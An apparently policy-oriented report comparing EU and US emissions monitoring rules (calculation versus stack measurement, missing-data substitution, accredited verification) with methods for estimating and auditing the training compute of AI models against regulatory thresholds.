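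√(2.7² + 1.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 3.3%

That meets a 5% limit even though two of the estimates are rough. But if all three errors are in the same direction, they add up to 5.3%. This could easily happen if the developer used one wrong utilisation figure throughout, which is another reason to require a second method.

The unreasonable-cost test would need a new basis, because it depends on the price of an allowance and a FLOP has no such price. The test could instead treat improvements as always reasonable if they cost up to a fixed share of the cost of the run, such as 0.1%. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, a run of 18.5 million chip-hours costs €37 million, so spending up to €37,000 on better records would count as reasonable.

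Approval could be a bottleneck because the AI Office has a small staff. The office could limit full approval to runs in the 5% band and register the rest. A plan would also reveal details of a model's design before release, and developers will resist this even though the Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential.

### When the method changes during a run

Factories generally change their fuels or equipment only occasionally. But a training run may last a few weeks, and the developer may alter it several times as results come in. The run could end before an authority approves a revised monitoring plan.

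Some changes make the formula itself wrong. If the developer switches to lower-precision arithmetic, peak speed roughly doubles on many chips. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a plan that kept the old peak speed could miss up to half of the later operations. Calculating each period separately fixes this, and the Commission's guidelines already suggest doing so when the number of chips changes. If the developer adds a stage in which the model learns from its own answers, the formula 6 × P × D covers the training on those answers but leaves out the computation used to generate them. Erben and colleagues say such methods blur the phases of development, which makes it harder to specify the streams in advance.

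Developers also sometimes abandon part of a run and restart from an earlier saved version. Suppose the steps that led to the final model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the abandoned stretch took another 8 × 10^23. The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold only if the abandoned stretch counts, which brings it to 1.03 × 10^25. The Commission's examples of what to count don't mention abandoned training. A plan would have to specify whether it counts before the run, when the developer doesn't yet know which answer it would prefer.

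The ETS practice of monitoring under the current and proposed plans at once would work well for training compute and require little extra effort. A developer that has kept its raw logs can recalculate the total under any method, whereas unmetered fuel use is hard to reconstruct. The authority could therefore let a training run continue while it considered a change to the plan, and use the higher of the two totals until it decided. Written procedures could cover foreseeable changes, such as moving to another cluster, while a new kind of training would count as a significant change, as a new fuel does under the ETS.

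Extending a run can create a problem even when the logs are good. A developer may plan a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, like the results and extend it to 9 × 10^24, which moves the run into the 5% band after most of the computation is done. ETS regulators can overlook a single year above a category limit because the next year's emissions will show whether it was an exception. A training run has only one total, so the developer would have to keep records good enough for the strictest tier from the first day of any run it might extend that far.

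## Calculating emissions or measuring them directly

An operator drawing up a monitoring plan can calculate its emissions from the fuel and materials it uses or measure the gas in its stack. An AI developer can likewise estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model. In the United States, two government agencies publish emissions figures for the same power plants, one from fuel records and the other largely from stack instruments. Researchers have used these figures to test how well the two methods agree.

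### Calculating from fuel and materials

For burning fuel, the EU's standard method multiplies four quantities:

Emissions = fuel quantity × heating value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The heating value is the energy in each tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that actually burns. Suppose a plant burns 100,000 tonnes of coal with a heating value of 0.025 terajoules (TJ) per tonne and an emission factor of 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per TJ. If all the carbon burns, the oxidation factor is 1 and the total is

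100,000 × 0.025 × 94.6 × 1 = 236,500 tonnes

If the operator analyses the ash and finds that 2% of the carbon didn't burn, the total falls to 231,770 tonnes and the operator needs 4,730 fewer allowances. The formula multiplies the four quantities together, so a 1% error in any of them changes the result by 1%.

Some emissions come from raw materials, such as limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide as it turns into lime. To calculate these emissions, the operator multiplies the quantity of material by an emission factor and by a conversion factor, which corrects for incomplete reactions. The operator may use the quantity of limestone going in or lime coming out, whichever gives better data.

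The standard method works poorly where much of the carbon ends up in a product, as it does in steelworks and chemical plants. For these sites the European Commission recommends a mass balance, which relies on the fact that carbon atoms don't disappear:

Emissions = 3.664 × (carbon entering − carbon leaving in products and waste)

Each tonne of carbon burned forms 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The coal in the example is about 64.5% carbon, so the balance gives the same 236,500 tonnes if no carbon remains in the ash.

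A mass balance becomes unreliable when most of the carbon stays in the product. Suppose a chemical plant takes in 100,000 tonnes of carbon and ships out 90,000 tonnes in its products, with each amount measured to within 1%. The calculated emissions are the difference, 10,000 tonnes of carbon. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in that figure is √(1,000² + 900²), or about 1,350 tonnes, which is roughly 13% of the emissions.

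An operator that leaves out an input reports too little, while one that leaves out an output reports too much and pays for the excess. The Commission therefore suggests that operators may be able to treat small amounts of carbon in slag or waste as zero, which saves analysis and gives a conservative estimate.

### Measuring in the stack

Continuous measurement needs two instruments, one for the concentration of the gas and one for the flow through the stack. The operator multiplies the two hourly averages to get each hour's emissions, then adds these up over the year. A boiler that releases a million cubic metres of flue gas an hour, 12% of it carbon dioxide, emits about 236 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour. At that rate, it would take roughly 1,000 hours to burn the coal in the example.

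Direct measurement works however many fuels a plant burns, so it suits plants that burn many kinds of waste. The EU also requires it for nitrous oxide from certain chemical processes, because the quantity of raw material doesn't determine how much of the gas is produced. But a site with many stacks needs many sets of instruments, and stack monitors miss gas that leaks from pipes or rises from an open furnace. The instruments also don't distinguish fossil carbon from carbon in biomass, which EU law counts as zero emissions if the biomass meets sustainability rules. The operator usually has to calculate the biomass share or analyse samples of the flue gas.

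EU rules treat stack measurement and calculation as equally acceptable, so an operator that measures doesn't have to show that its instruments are more accurate than a calculation. The permitted uncertainty for measured carbon dioxide ranges from 10% at tier 1 to 2.5% at tier 4. The operator must support the measured total with a calculated one, which doesn't have to meet any tier. It must also follow a standard under which accredited laboratories calibrate the measurement system and test it every year, and its monitoring plan must provide for gaps in the instrument data.

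### What happened when researchers compared the two

American rules require coal-fired units to measure carbon dioxide in the stack, while gas and oil units may calculate it from fuel. McKinney, Tafoya and Zintgraff (2023), of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), report in *Part 75 Monitoring Methodologies* that only 15% of units measure carbon dioxide in the stack but that these units account for 58% of the emissions. They call stack monitoring the most accurate method.

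Comparisons with fuel records give reason to doubt this. Ackerman and Sundquist (2008), in *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets*, matched 2,900 plants in the EPA's data for 2004 with figures the Energy Information Administration calculated from fuel use. The national totals differed by 3.5%, but the average gap for individual plants, ignoring its direction, was 16.9%.

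Part of that gap had nothing to do with instruments. The EPA counted biomass as zero and took 70% off the emissions of plants burning solid waste, and the other agency apparently did neither. Ackerman and Sundquist therefore set aside the plants that burned such fuels and sorted the rest by the method behind the EPA's figure:

| Method behind the EPA figure | Plants | Average gap, ignoring direction | Average gap, with direction |
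|---|---|---|---|
| Stack measurement | 828 | 16.6% | EPA 5.4% higher |
| Fuel calculation | 1,535 | 5.5% | EPA 1.9% higher |
| Both, for different units | 285 | 24.4% | EPA 21.7% higher |

Where both agencies used fuel data, the gap was still 5.5%, a third of that at stack-measured plants. Among the fuel-data plants that produced only electricity, and not heat for sale, it fell to 1.9%. Ackerman and Sundquist couldn't explain the large gap at plants that mixed the methods.

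Their comparison shows that the methods disagree but not which one is wrong. *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (2013) examined this question using 2009 data. On average the stack figures were 0.7% below the fuel figures, but for individual plants the difference ranged over ±10.8% (two standard deviations). The study then divided both totals for each plant by the electricity it generated. Real differences in efficiency between plants affect both sets of rates equally, so the 30% wider spread in the stack-based rates points to extra error in the stack data.

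A regression supported the same conclusion. Random error in the variable used for prediction flattens the fitted line. Predicting stack-based rates from fuel-based rates gave a slope of 1.01, about what one would expect if the fuel data contained little error. The reverse regression, which predicted fuel-based rates from stack-based ones, gave a slope of only 0.60.

The flow meter is the most likely source of the extra spread. Operators check the concentration instrument every day against bottled gas of known composition, and over a year its random errors largely cancel out. They can't check a flow meter that way because it would take an enormous known volume of flue gas. Instead, testers compare it once or twice a year with a second flow measurement, which can also be wrong if the gas swirls or slows near the stack wall. Plants that relied on an older version of this test reported higher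 emissions than their fuel use implied. But flow bias explained less than half of the extra spread, and the study did not identify the cause of the rest.

Fuel records also have weaknesses. Commercial scales weigh coal deliveries to within 0.25%, but stockpile surveys are accurate only to within about 5%, which matters when a plant burns much more or less coal than it buys. The study estimated the error in the fuel-based totals to be at least ±1.6% on average and at least ±7.2% at the worst plant, not counting any undetected bias. The evidence still favours fuel records for annual totals at coal plants. McKinney and colleagues counted how many units use each method but did not compare the results, so their analysis is not evidence against this conclusion.

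Later work found more mundane problems. *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019) examined 2013 data for 1,065 plants and corrected the known errors, such as boilers missing from one of the data sets. For about 11% of the plants, no objective correction was possible, and the two totals sometimes differed by more than 20% because of missing units, confused plant identities, mismatched dates or apparent misreporting. ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016) reported that Kevin Gurney, who led another study of power-plant data, thought the errors were too large for the data to be used to enforce a policy.

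The errors matter little in a national inventory because they largely cancel across sites, but in a carbon market each site pays for its own emissions. At a plant that emits a million tonnes, a 10.8% difference is 108,000 allowances, worth about €8.6 million at €80 each. A compute threshold is more like the market than the inventory because the law applies it to one model at a time, so an error in one model's figure can't be offset by errors in others.

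### Two ways to count a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. The hardware formula (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation) gives

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model formula is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, or four. If the model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 25 trillion tokens, the total is

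6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results are within 4% of each other, but this is a real cross-check only if the 40% utilisation figure comes from readings on the chips. Developers commonly state utilisation as the tokens they processed per second, divided by the most that the hardware could have processed given the model's design. That calculation already contains the model formula. In the example, it gives a utilisation of 38.6%, and putting 38.6% into the hardware formula returns exactly 6.0 × 10^25. An auditor would learn nothing from this agreement, because the second estimate is calculated from the first.

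Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs only 40% of its peak operations. Entering 100% instead of 40% would raise the total in the example to 1.6 × 10^26. If the auditor has no reading, the range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give for language models puts the total between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.3 × 10^25.

The model formula has traps of its own:

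- In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that are active for a given token count. If 40 billion of 400 billion parameters are active, using the full number overstates the compute tenfold.
- Tokens count every time the model trains on them. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of the dataset would report less than a hundredth of the true figure.
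- Parameters that the developer keeps frozen during a training stage cost about four operations per token instead of six.
- Long texts add work that the formula leaves out, because the model relates the words of a text to one another.

For ordinary language models, the simple formula for training compute gives nearly the same result as a detailed calculation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with the detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Very long texts made up only about 5% of that model's training, and a developer that trained mostly on such texts would need the detailed calculation.

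The 6% gap is between two versions of one method, like the gap between two agencies working from fuel records. Hardware and model estimates differ by more. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The two estimates typically differed by a factor of 1.4, and the difference reached a factor of two where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Developers have better records than outsiders, so their estimates should agree more closely, but no published study has tested this on internal logs the way the power-plant studies tested emissions estimates. Until one does, the 5% limit suggested above for runs near the threshold is based only on arithmetic.

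Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any kind of training, and reveals less about a model's design. Their sample guidance nevertheless calls for both estimates and uses their harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to the lower number. That could matter near a threshold such as 10^25. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24 and the ordinary mean is 1.05 × 10^25. A regulator worried about underreporting would do better to use the higher estimate until the developer explains the gap.

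### Why chips can do more work than the formula counts

During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate results called activations, which it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them during the backward pass.

If the developer recalculates all the activations, each token requires a second forward pass, and the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. In the example, they would carry out 8.0 × 10^25 operations, a third more than the model formula gives. They would run at 51% of their peak, while the utilisation calculated from tokens would stay at 38.6%. Recalculating only some of the activations produces a smaller gap. Recomputation may also explain part of the factor of 1.4 between published estimates, if only some developers included it in their utilisation figures.

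The Commission excludes recomputation from the total, so the figure to report in the example is 6.0 × 10^25, even though the chips did more work. The exclusion makes sense because calculating the same numbers twice doesn't improve the model, and counting the repeated work would give a developer with less memory a higher total. But the hardware formula in the guidelines uses "GPU utilisation", and the guidelines don't specify whether this includes the repeated work. A developer that reads utilisation from its chips has to subtract the recomputation.

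Close to the threshold, that adjustment can determine whether a developer has to notify. If a model needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the model formula and was trained with full recomputation, its chips performed about 1.07 × 10^25 operations, but the developer would not have to notify. An auditor who saw only the chip readings would suspect underreporting, while accepting the developer's explanation without checking would miss a developer that claimed full recomputation and had done none. The training code shows which activations the developer discarded, so the auditor needs to see the code or at least its settings.

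The Commission's other exclusions are just as hard to apply to hardware counts, which is why Erben and colleagues had advised against excluding particular techniques. Current tools can't even divide a chip's utilisation among the jobs that share it. A hardware total for a whole cluster is therefore an upper limit, from which the developer subtracts whatever it can justify excluding.

### Is anything in training conserved?

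Fuel calculations and stack measurements can check each other because all the carbon that enters a boiler has to leave in the gas or the ash. If the two differ widely, at least one of the figures is wrong. Training compute can't be checked in this way because arithmetic operations leave no material to weigh.

Part of the chemistry has a counterpart in AI training. The six operations per parameter and token follow from the mathematics of training, much as 3.664 follows from the weights of carbon and oxygen atoms. An auditor with access to the finished model can also count its parameters, but can't determine how many tokens it was trained on, because the weights don't record it. An emissions inspector would be in the same position if they knew the exact carbon content of the coal but had to rely on the operator's word for how many tonnes were burned.

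Chip time comes closer to a conserved quantity. The 20,000 chips in the example had 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days, and each of those hours went to the main run, to other jobs or to standing idle. An auditor could ask the developer to account for all of them, as a mass balance accounts for all the carbon on a site. The developer then couldn't report fewer hours for the main run without reporting more for other jobs or idle time, and the auditor could ask for evidence of those. Like a mass balance that omits an input, though, this accounting would miss any chips the auditor didn't know about, such as others the developer may have rented.

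Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could infer hardware hours from energy use, which would provide an outside check on reported chip time. If each chip drew one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the run would use about 43 gigawatt-hours, which the utility's meter would record. But the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the type of chip, the precision of the arithmetic and the efficiency of the software, and halving a chip's utilisation doesn't halve its power draw. A regulator could use the meter readings to catch a developer that reported 30 days of training when it had run for 90, but not to tell whether utilisation was 35% or 45%.

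Erben and colleagues also raise the possibility of estimating training compute from a model's performance, since models trained with more compute generally predict text better. This would not require access to the developer's records. But unlike the carbon content of coal, the relationship between compute and performance changes whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train, so a surprisingly good model could result from hidden compute or a better method.

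### Counters on the chip

The nearest equivalent of a stack monitor would be a counter built into each chip to record the operations it performs. The developer would pass on the readings, each with a cryptographic signature, a code that shows which chip produced the reading and reveals any later change to it. Erben and colleagues describe a related 2023 proposal by Shavit, in which chips log their activity, regulators regularly inspect the logs, and authorities track chips through the supply chain to know which ones exist.

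A counter would be easier to test than a stack monitor. The flow meter's main problem is that nobody can produce a known volume of flue gas to test it with, whereas a known amount of computation is easy to produce. Multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, so a tester could run that job on any chip and compare the counter's reading with that figure.

A counter also could not distinguish training from evaluation or recomputation, just as stack instruments can't distinguish biomass emissions from coal emissions. Suppose the signed counters on the 20,000 chips added up to 8.4 × 10^25. The model formula accounts for 6.0 × 10^25, and full recomputation for another 2.0 × 10^25. The remaining 4 × 10^24 is less than 5% of the total and might consist of evaluations and failed experiments. But it is also 40% of the EU threshold, enough to train a sizeable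 second model or make an undeclared contribution to one. As with stack monitors in the EU, the reading would have to be accompanied by a calculation, and the auditor would have to investigate any compute the calculation didn't explain.

Measuring training compute directly would also mean maintaining far more instruments. A power plant may have a handful of stacks, while a large training run has tens of thousands of chips, some of which fail during the run. Erben and colleagues estimate that a run with 100,000 chips would have a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs from every chip. Signed counters would make an average trustworthy only if the auditor also had a complete list of the chips, including those that failed and their replacements. Computation on a missing chip would go uncounted, like gas escaping from a leaking pipe.

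The technology was not ready when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025. They judged that a comprehensive system could be highly effective against both underreported and undeclared training, but that it would take a concerted global effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. The system would also need a technical standard, laboratories competent to test the devices and a schedule of repeat tests, all of which stack monitors already have. Chips without counters would stay in use for years after the first chips with counters came out, so a developer could use the older hardware for any run it wanted to hide.

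An auditor could get part of the benefit now by watching the developer repeat a short piece of the training. The developer would restart the run from a saved version of the model and repeat a few hundred steps while existing profiling software counted the operations in each step. The auditor could then establish the operations per step and the extent of recomputation without relying on the developer's utilisation figure. The number of steps in the full run would still come from the developer's logs.

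## Missing data and conservative default values

Emissions data can go missing when a meter fails or a laboratory loses a sample. If an operator could leave the gap blank or fill it with a low guess, each failure would reduce the allowances it owes, and it would have little reason to repair the meter. Emissions rules therefore require a substitute figure that is unlikely to be too low. An AI developer can also lose some of a training run's logs, but a high substitute figure often has no downside for the developer.

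### Filling gaps under EU rules

Under the current rule, Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting*, an operator must make a conservative estimate for the period and the quantity with missing data. If it has no written procedure for this, it must write one and ask the authority to approve the change to its monitoring plan. Under *Article 18 Verification of methods applied for missing data*, the verifier checks whether the method suited the situation and whether the operator applied it correctly.

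In EU law, an estimate is conservative if its assumptions ensure that emissions are not underestimated. The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013), guidance on an earlier version of the regulation, suggests that the estimate should equal or exceed the true figure 95% of the time. This is more workable than a literal reading of the definition, which could mean always using the highest conceivable figure.

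The guidance ranks ways to fill a data gap. The operator first tries to recover data of the same quality. If it has only a less accurate backup meter, it increases the reading by the difference in accuracy. For example, if the plan requires 1.5% and the backup meter achieves 4%, the operator adds 2.5%. Without a backup meter, it can use a published value plus that value's uncertainty, or an estimate from related measurements or past records plus two standard deviations. The last resort is an expert's opinion, and the expert has to explain why emissions could not have been higher.

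Suppose the coal plant in the previous section has no heating value for 10,000 tonnes of coal. Its past deliveries averaged 0.025 TJ per tonne, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The operator would use 0.026, which adds 946 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the plant's reported emissions, or about €76,000 at €80 an allowance. This value is stricter than the 95% aim if the missing coal came in many deliveries, because an average over many deliveries varies much less than a single delivery.

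The Commission's guidance also discusses a standard safety margin, such as 5%, but concludes that no single margin suits every case. A margin of 2% might be too large for a quantity that follows a steady trend and too small for one that changes with the seasons.

### When no acceptable report arrives

Better Regulation's *Article 70 Determination of emissions by the competent authority* requires the authority to make its own conservative estimate if the operator misses the deadline for a verified report, if the verified report breaks the monitoring rules, or if the verification did not follow the rules. If a verifier has noted small errors that the operator left uncorrected, the authority also assesses those and makes an estimate where appropriate.

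The 2013 guidance says that the operator has usually forgotten to send the report or the verifier has not finished in time. The data exist, so the authority can use them without adding a margin. The hardest cases are sites that should have been in the ETS but never joined. They have no monitoring plan, so the authority has to treat the whole data flow as a gap, although the company may still have usable fuel records.

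The guidance advises authorities to limit the estimate to the affected source streams, ask the operator for other evidence and consider a site visit. If one laboratory result is missing, the authority therefore doesn't replace the whole year's figures.

### Rising substitute values at American power plants

The US monitoring rule for power plants, Part 75, replaces most of this judgement with a formula. Every operating hour, the plant's software recalculates each monitor's availability, which is the share of the previous 8,760 operating hours (a year of continuous running) with valid data. The software may go back up to three years to collect those hours.

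The substitute value rises as availability falls. The bands below come from eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, which also covers carbon dioxide monitors. The last column applies them to a two-day outage at the boiler in the previous section, which emits 236 tonnes an hour at a concentration of 12%. In this example, the boiler's recent readings had a 90th percentile of 12.5%, a 95th percentile of 13% and a maximum of 13.5%.

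| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Tonnes added in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 470 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 940 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same | 1,420 |
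| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 1,890 |

The last row uses a maximum potential concentration of 14%, the value the EPA proposed for boilers in 1998. Flow monitors have the same availability bands, but their substitute values come from the last 2,160 valid hours at a similar level of output.

eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* explains that an operator can avoid substitution by switching to a certified backup monitor. The rules are also more lenient for new carbon dioxide monitors. Until a new monitor has recorded 720 valid hours, the operator fills any gap with the average of the readings from the hours before and after it, provided that earlier valid data exist.

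The EPA originally proposed to treat availability below 80% as a violation. After commenters objected, EPA (1999) required the maximum value instead. The agency argued that this still gave operators a strong incentive to maintain availability, without requiring officials to find out why a monitor had failed. But a rule that applies regardless of why data are missing may need exceptions in an emergency. In April 2020 the agency temporarily changed the substitution rules for plants whose quality tests the pandemic had delayed, according to EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*.

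The formula doesn't rule out underreporting. A monitor with 95% availability can miss 438 hours a year, and if each gap lasts no more than 24 hours, the operator fills it with an average. A plant that burned higher-sulphur coal for 20 hours while its sulphur dioxide monitor was down could report less than it emitted. Detecting this would require other evidence, such as fuel records.

### Did monitors become more reliable?

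Availability rose in the programme's first years. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1998) gives these averages:

| Monitor | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 94.7% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 91.8% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| Gas flow | 95.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% |

Median monitor availability kept rising. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997), an EPA conference paper, put it at 98% in the second quarter of 1996. By 2020 the medians for carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and flow were all above 99.5% (EPA, 2021). A separate EPA (2021) analysis of substitute data found that plants used substitute values in 0.6% of the hours they reported from 2015 to 2019. About 42% of those substituted hours were in the category most likely to overstate emissions.

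In *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006) argue that the substitution rules are much of the reason operators maintain their monitors, because poor availability makes them overreport and therefore use up more allowances. The EPA, where all three worked, had chosen the availability bands from historical data on how reliable such monitors were.

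The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Substitution rules applied to all the programme's plants from the start, so there is no comparison group, and operators would probably have got better at running new equipment anyway. Medians also kept rising long after they passed 95%, above which the formula offers no further reward. Some operators may have wanted a safety margin, but better instruments and routine maintenance probably explain part of the later improvement.

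### How high a default should be

A default value can stand in for a measurement that the operator never made, as well as for one that it lost. An operator that cares only about cost will choose to measure if

P × (D − T) > M

where P is the price of an allowance, D the emissions under the default, T the true emissions and M the cost of measuring. If measuring costs €40,000 and allowances cost €80, the default has to exceed the true figure by more than 500 tonnes.

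A default set at the average fails this test for many operators. Suppose three plants emit 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 tonnes, and the default is 100,000. The cleanest plant measures its emissions because that saves it money, while the other two use the default. Together they report 290,000 tonnes instead of the actual 300,000, even though the default equals the average. With a default of 115,000 tonnes, all three would measure. The EU adds mark-ups to its default values for some imported goods, partly for this reason.

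A very high default creates a different problem, because it raises the reward for inventing a measurement. Forgery pays if

P × (D − T) > chance of being caught × penalty

In the example of the missing heating value, an honest operator pays about €76,000 extra. If the operator could instead invent a plausible laboratory result with a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed €760,000 to deter it. In China's carbon market, a high default for the carbon content of coal gave power companies a motive to falsify samples.

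Operators can face this temptation without having planned anything. Schakenbach and colleagues describe testing firms that carried out or calculated a test wrongly and told the plant only weeks later. If the plant then learns that it failed, it must replace readings it had thought were valid with costly substitute values. In response, the EPA and others worked on a scheme to certify testers' competence.

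A regulator therefore has to set the default high enough to make measuring worthwhile but not so high that forgery becomes worth the risk. A regulator that is better at catching forgeries can set a higher default. Part 75 also eases the problem by starting with a low default, so an operator with a well-maintained monitor gains little by hiding a brief failure.

### Ten days without logs

Suppose the developer of the 20,000-chip run in the previous section has lost the utilisation logs for ten of its 90 days. With complete logs the total was 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but now it depends on how the developer fills the gap:

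| Utilisation assumed for the ten days | FLOP in the gap | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None (gap left out) | 0 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 40%, the average of the other days | 6.9 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 46%, if that was the highest recorded | 7.9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 60%, the top of the usual range | 1.04 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 100%, full peak speed | 1.73 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Filling the gap with the average leaves the total unchanged, while assuming full peak speed raises it by 17%. Full peak is a much harsher assumption than the maximum in Part 75, because the chips' peak speed is two and a half times their normal speed, while the boiler's maximum concentration was only about a sixth above its normal level. No one trains a language model at peak speed.

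The substitute value also depends on the period used to measure log availability. Logs exist for 80 of this run's 90 days, or 89%, so the Part 75 bands would require the highest recorded value. If the auditor instead used the cluster's last 8,760 operating hours and found no other gaps, availability would be 97% and the 90th percentile would apply. The longer period is fairer to a developer that normally keeps good records, but it requires the developer to keep logs for all its work, including work on other models.

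Under the EU's order of preference, the developer should first look for other data of the same quality. Training software usually saves copies of the model at intervals, with a count of the steps completed. Copies from just before and just after the gap would show how many tokens the model processed in those ten days, and the developer could then calculate the compute with the model formula. The developer would need a default value only if these records were missing too.

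Missing data can also make it unclear which number format the chips used, and therefore what their peak speed was. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format and using its peak speed, and they accept that this may overstate the total.

In the example, assuming an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one for the missing ten days at 40% utilisation would double the compute in the gap and bring the total to 6.9 × 10^25. If the format were unclear for the whole run, the total would rise to 1.24 × 10^26, above the thresholds in California and New York. The developer would therefore have good reason to keep its configuration files, which record the format and cost little to store.

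### When a higher figure costs nothing

An operator in the ETS has to surrender an allowance for every tonne that a conservative estimate adds. The developer in the example pays nothing for the extra FLOP, because its model is above the EU threshold and below the American ones whether it reports 5.5 × 10^25 or 7.3 × 10^25. A similar overestimate would not move a developer with a total of 10^24 FLOP across a threshold either, so neither developer has a financial reason to keep better logs.

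Close to the threshold, a conservative default can have too strong an effect. Suppose a developer has logs for 80 days that add up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and has lost the logs for another ten days. Filling the gap with the average gives a total of 9 × 10^24, and assuming 60% utilisation gives 9.5 × 10^24. Assuming full peak speed gives 1.05 × 10^25, which crosses the threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties that follow. It would then have a strong motive to fabricate the missing logs.

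One remedy is for the law to presume that a model has crossed the threshold if the gap in the data leaves room for a total above 10^25 FLOP. The presumption would stand until the developer proved otherwise, for instance with saved copies of the model or cloud invoices. To limit the motive for forgery, regulators could assume 60% utilisation for a developer with otherwise good logs and full peak speed only for one with poor records. If a developer provided no acceptable records at all, the authority would apply the equivalent of Article 70 and assume that every chip in the cluster ran at its peak for the whole period, which gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the 20,000-chip example.

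A presumption has no effect on developers already above the threshold, so their cost has to depend on the missing logs rather than the total. The authority could require them to pay for an observed repeat of a short stretch of the missing training, as described in the previous section. Two hours on 20,000 chips would take 40,000 chip-hours, or €80,000 at the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A fee for each unlogged chip-hour would be simpler, but legislators would have to set the rate without a market price to guide them.

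A gap in the logs can hide a separate training run even if it doesn't affect the developer's duties for the main model. At 60% utilisation, ten days on 20,000 chips is enough for a run of just over 10^25 FLOP, which the developer would have to notify separately. An auditor should therefore treat unlogged chip time as a possible undeclared run until the developer accounts for it. If saved copies of the main model show that it advanced at its normal pace throughout the ten days, little chip time was left for another run. If it barely advanced, the auditor should ask the developer how the chips were used.

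## What accredited verifiers do and how they are licensed

An operator compiles its measurements and substitute values into one annual report, which a verifier examines before the authority relies on it. The European Commission's Accreditation and Verification Regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), sets the rules for that examination. It requires verifiers to be independent of both the operator and the authority, and to plan their work assuming that the report may contain serious errors.

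### One verification from contract to opinion

Suppose the coal plant in the earlier sections burned 100,000 tonnes of coal and emitted 236,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but its draft report gives 223,658 tonnes because of two unnoticed errors.

Before accepting the work, the verifier must check that its accreditation covers the plant's activity and that it has enough competent staff. It also estimates the time it will need. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if it finds errors or if the data are more complex than expected. On a fixed fee, a verifier would lose money whenever it followed up a suspicious figure.

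The operator then gives the verifier its permit, approved monitoring plan, risk assessment, evidence of its meters' accuracy and correspondence with the authority. A new verifier also receives the previous year's verification report. The verifier uses these documents to carry out a strategic analysis, which is an overview of the plant's equipment, fuels and data systems. The verifier checks that the plan is the latest approved version and that the verification team and the time allowed are still adequate.

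A risk analysis comes next. Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises in the first place, control risk is the chance that the operator's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too. EU law doesn't prescribe a formula for combining them, but financial auditors often multiply them:

Risk of a wrong opinion = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

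At the coal plant, a clerk copies delivery tickets into a spreadsheet by hand and a colleague checks some of the entries. If the verifier puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, and will accept a 5% risk of a wrong opinion, the detection risk can be as high as 25%. If nobody checked the clerk's work, the control risk would be 100%, and the verifier would have to test more deliveries to bring the detection risk down to 10%.

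The verifier writes a plan for testing both the operator's controls and its data. It checks for implausible patterns, such as a month in which the coal plant seems to have generated far more electricity per tonne of coal than in any other. It also traces figures back to their original source, repeats calculations and compares the operator's records with outside ones, such as suppliers' invoices.

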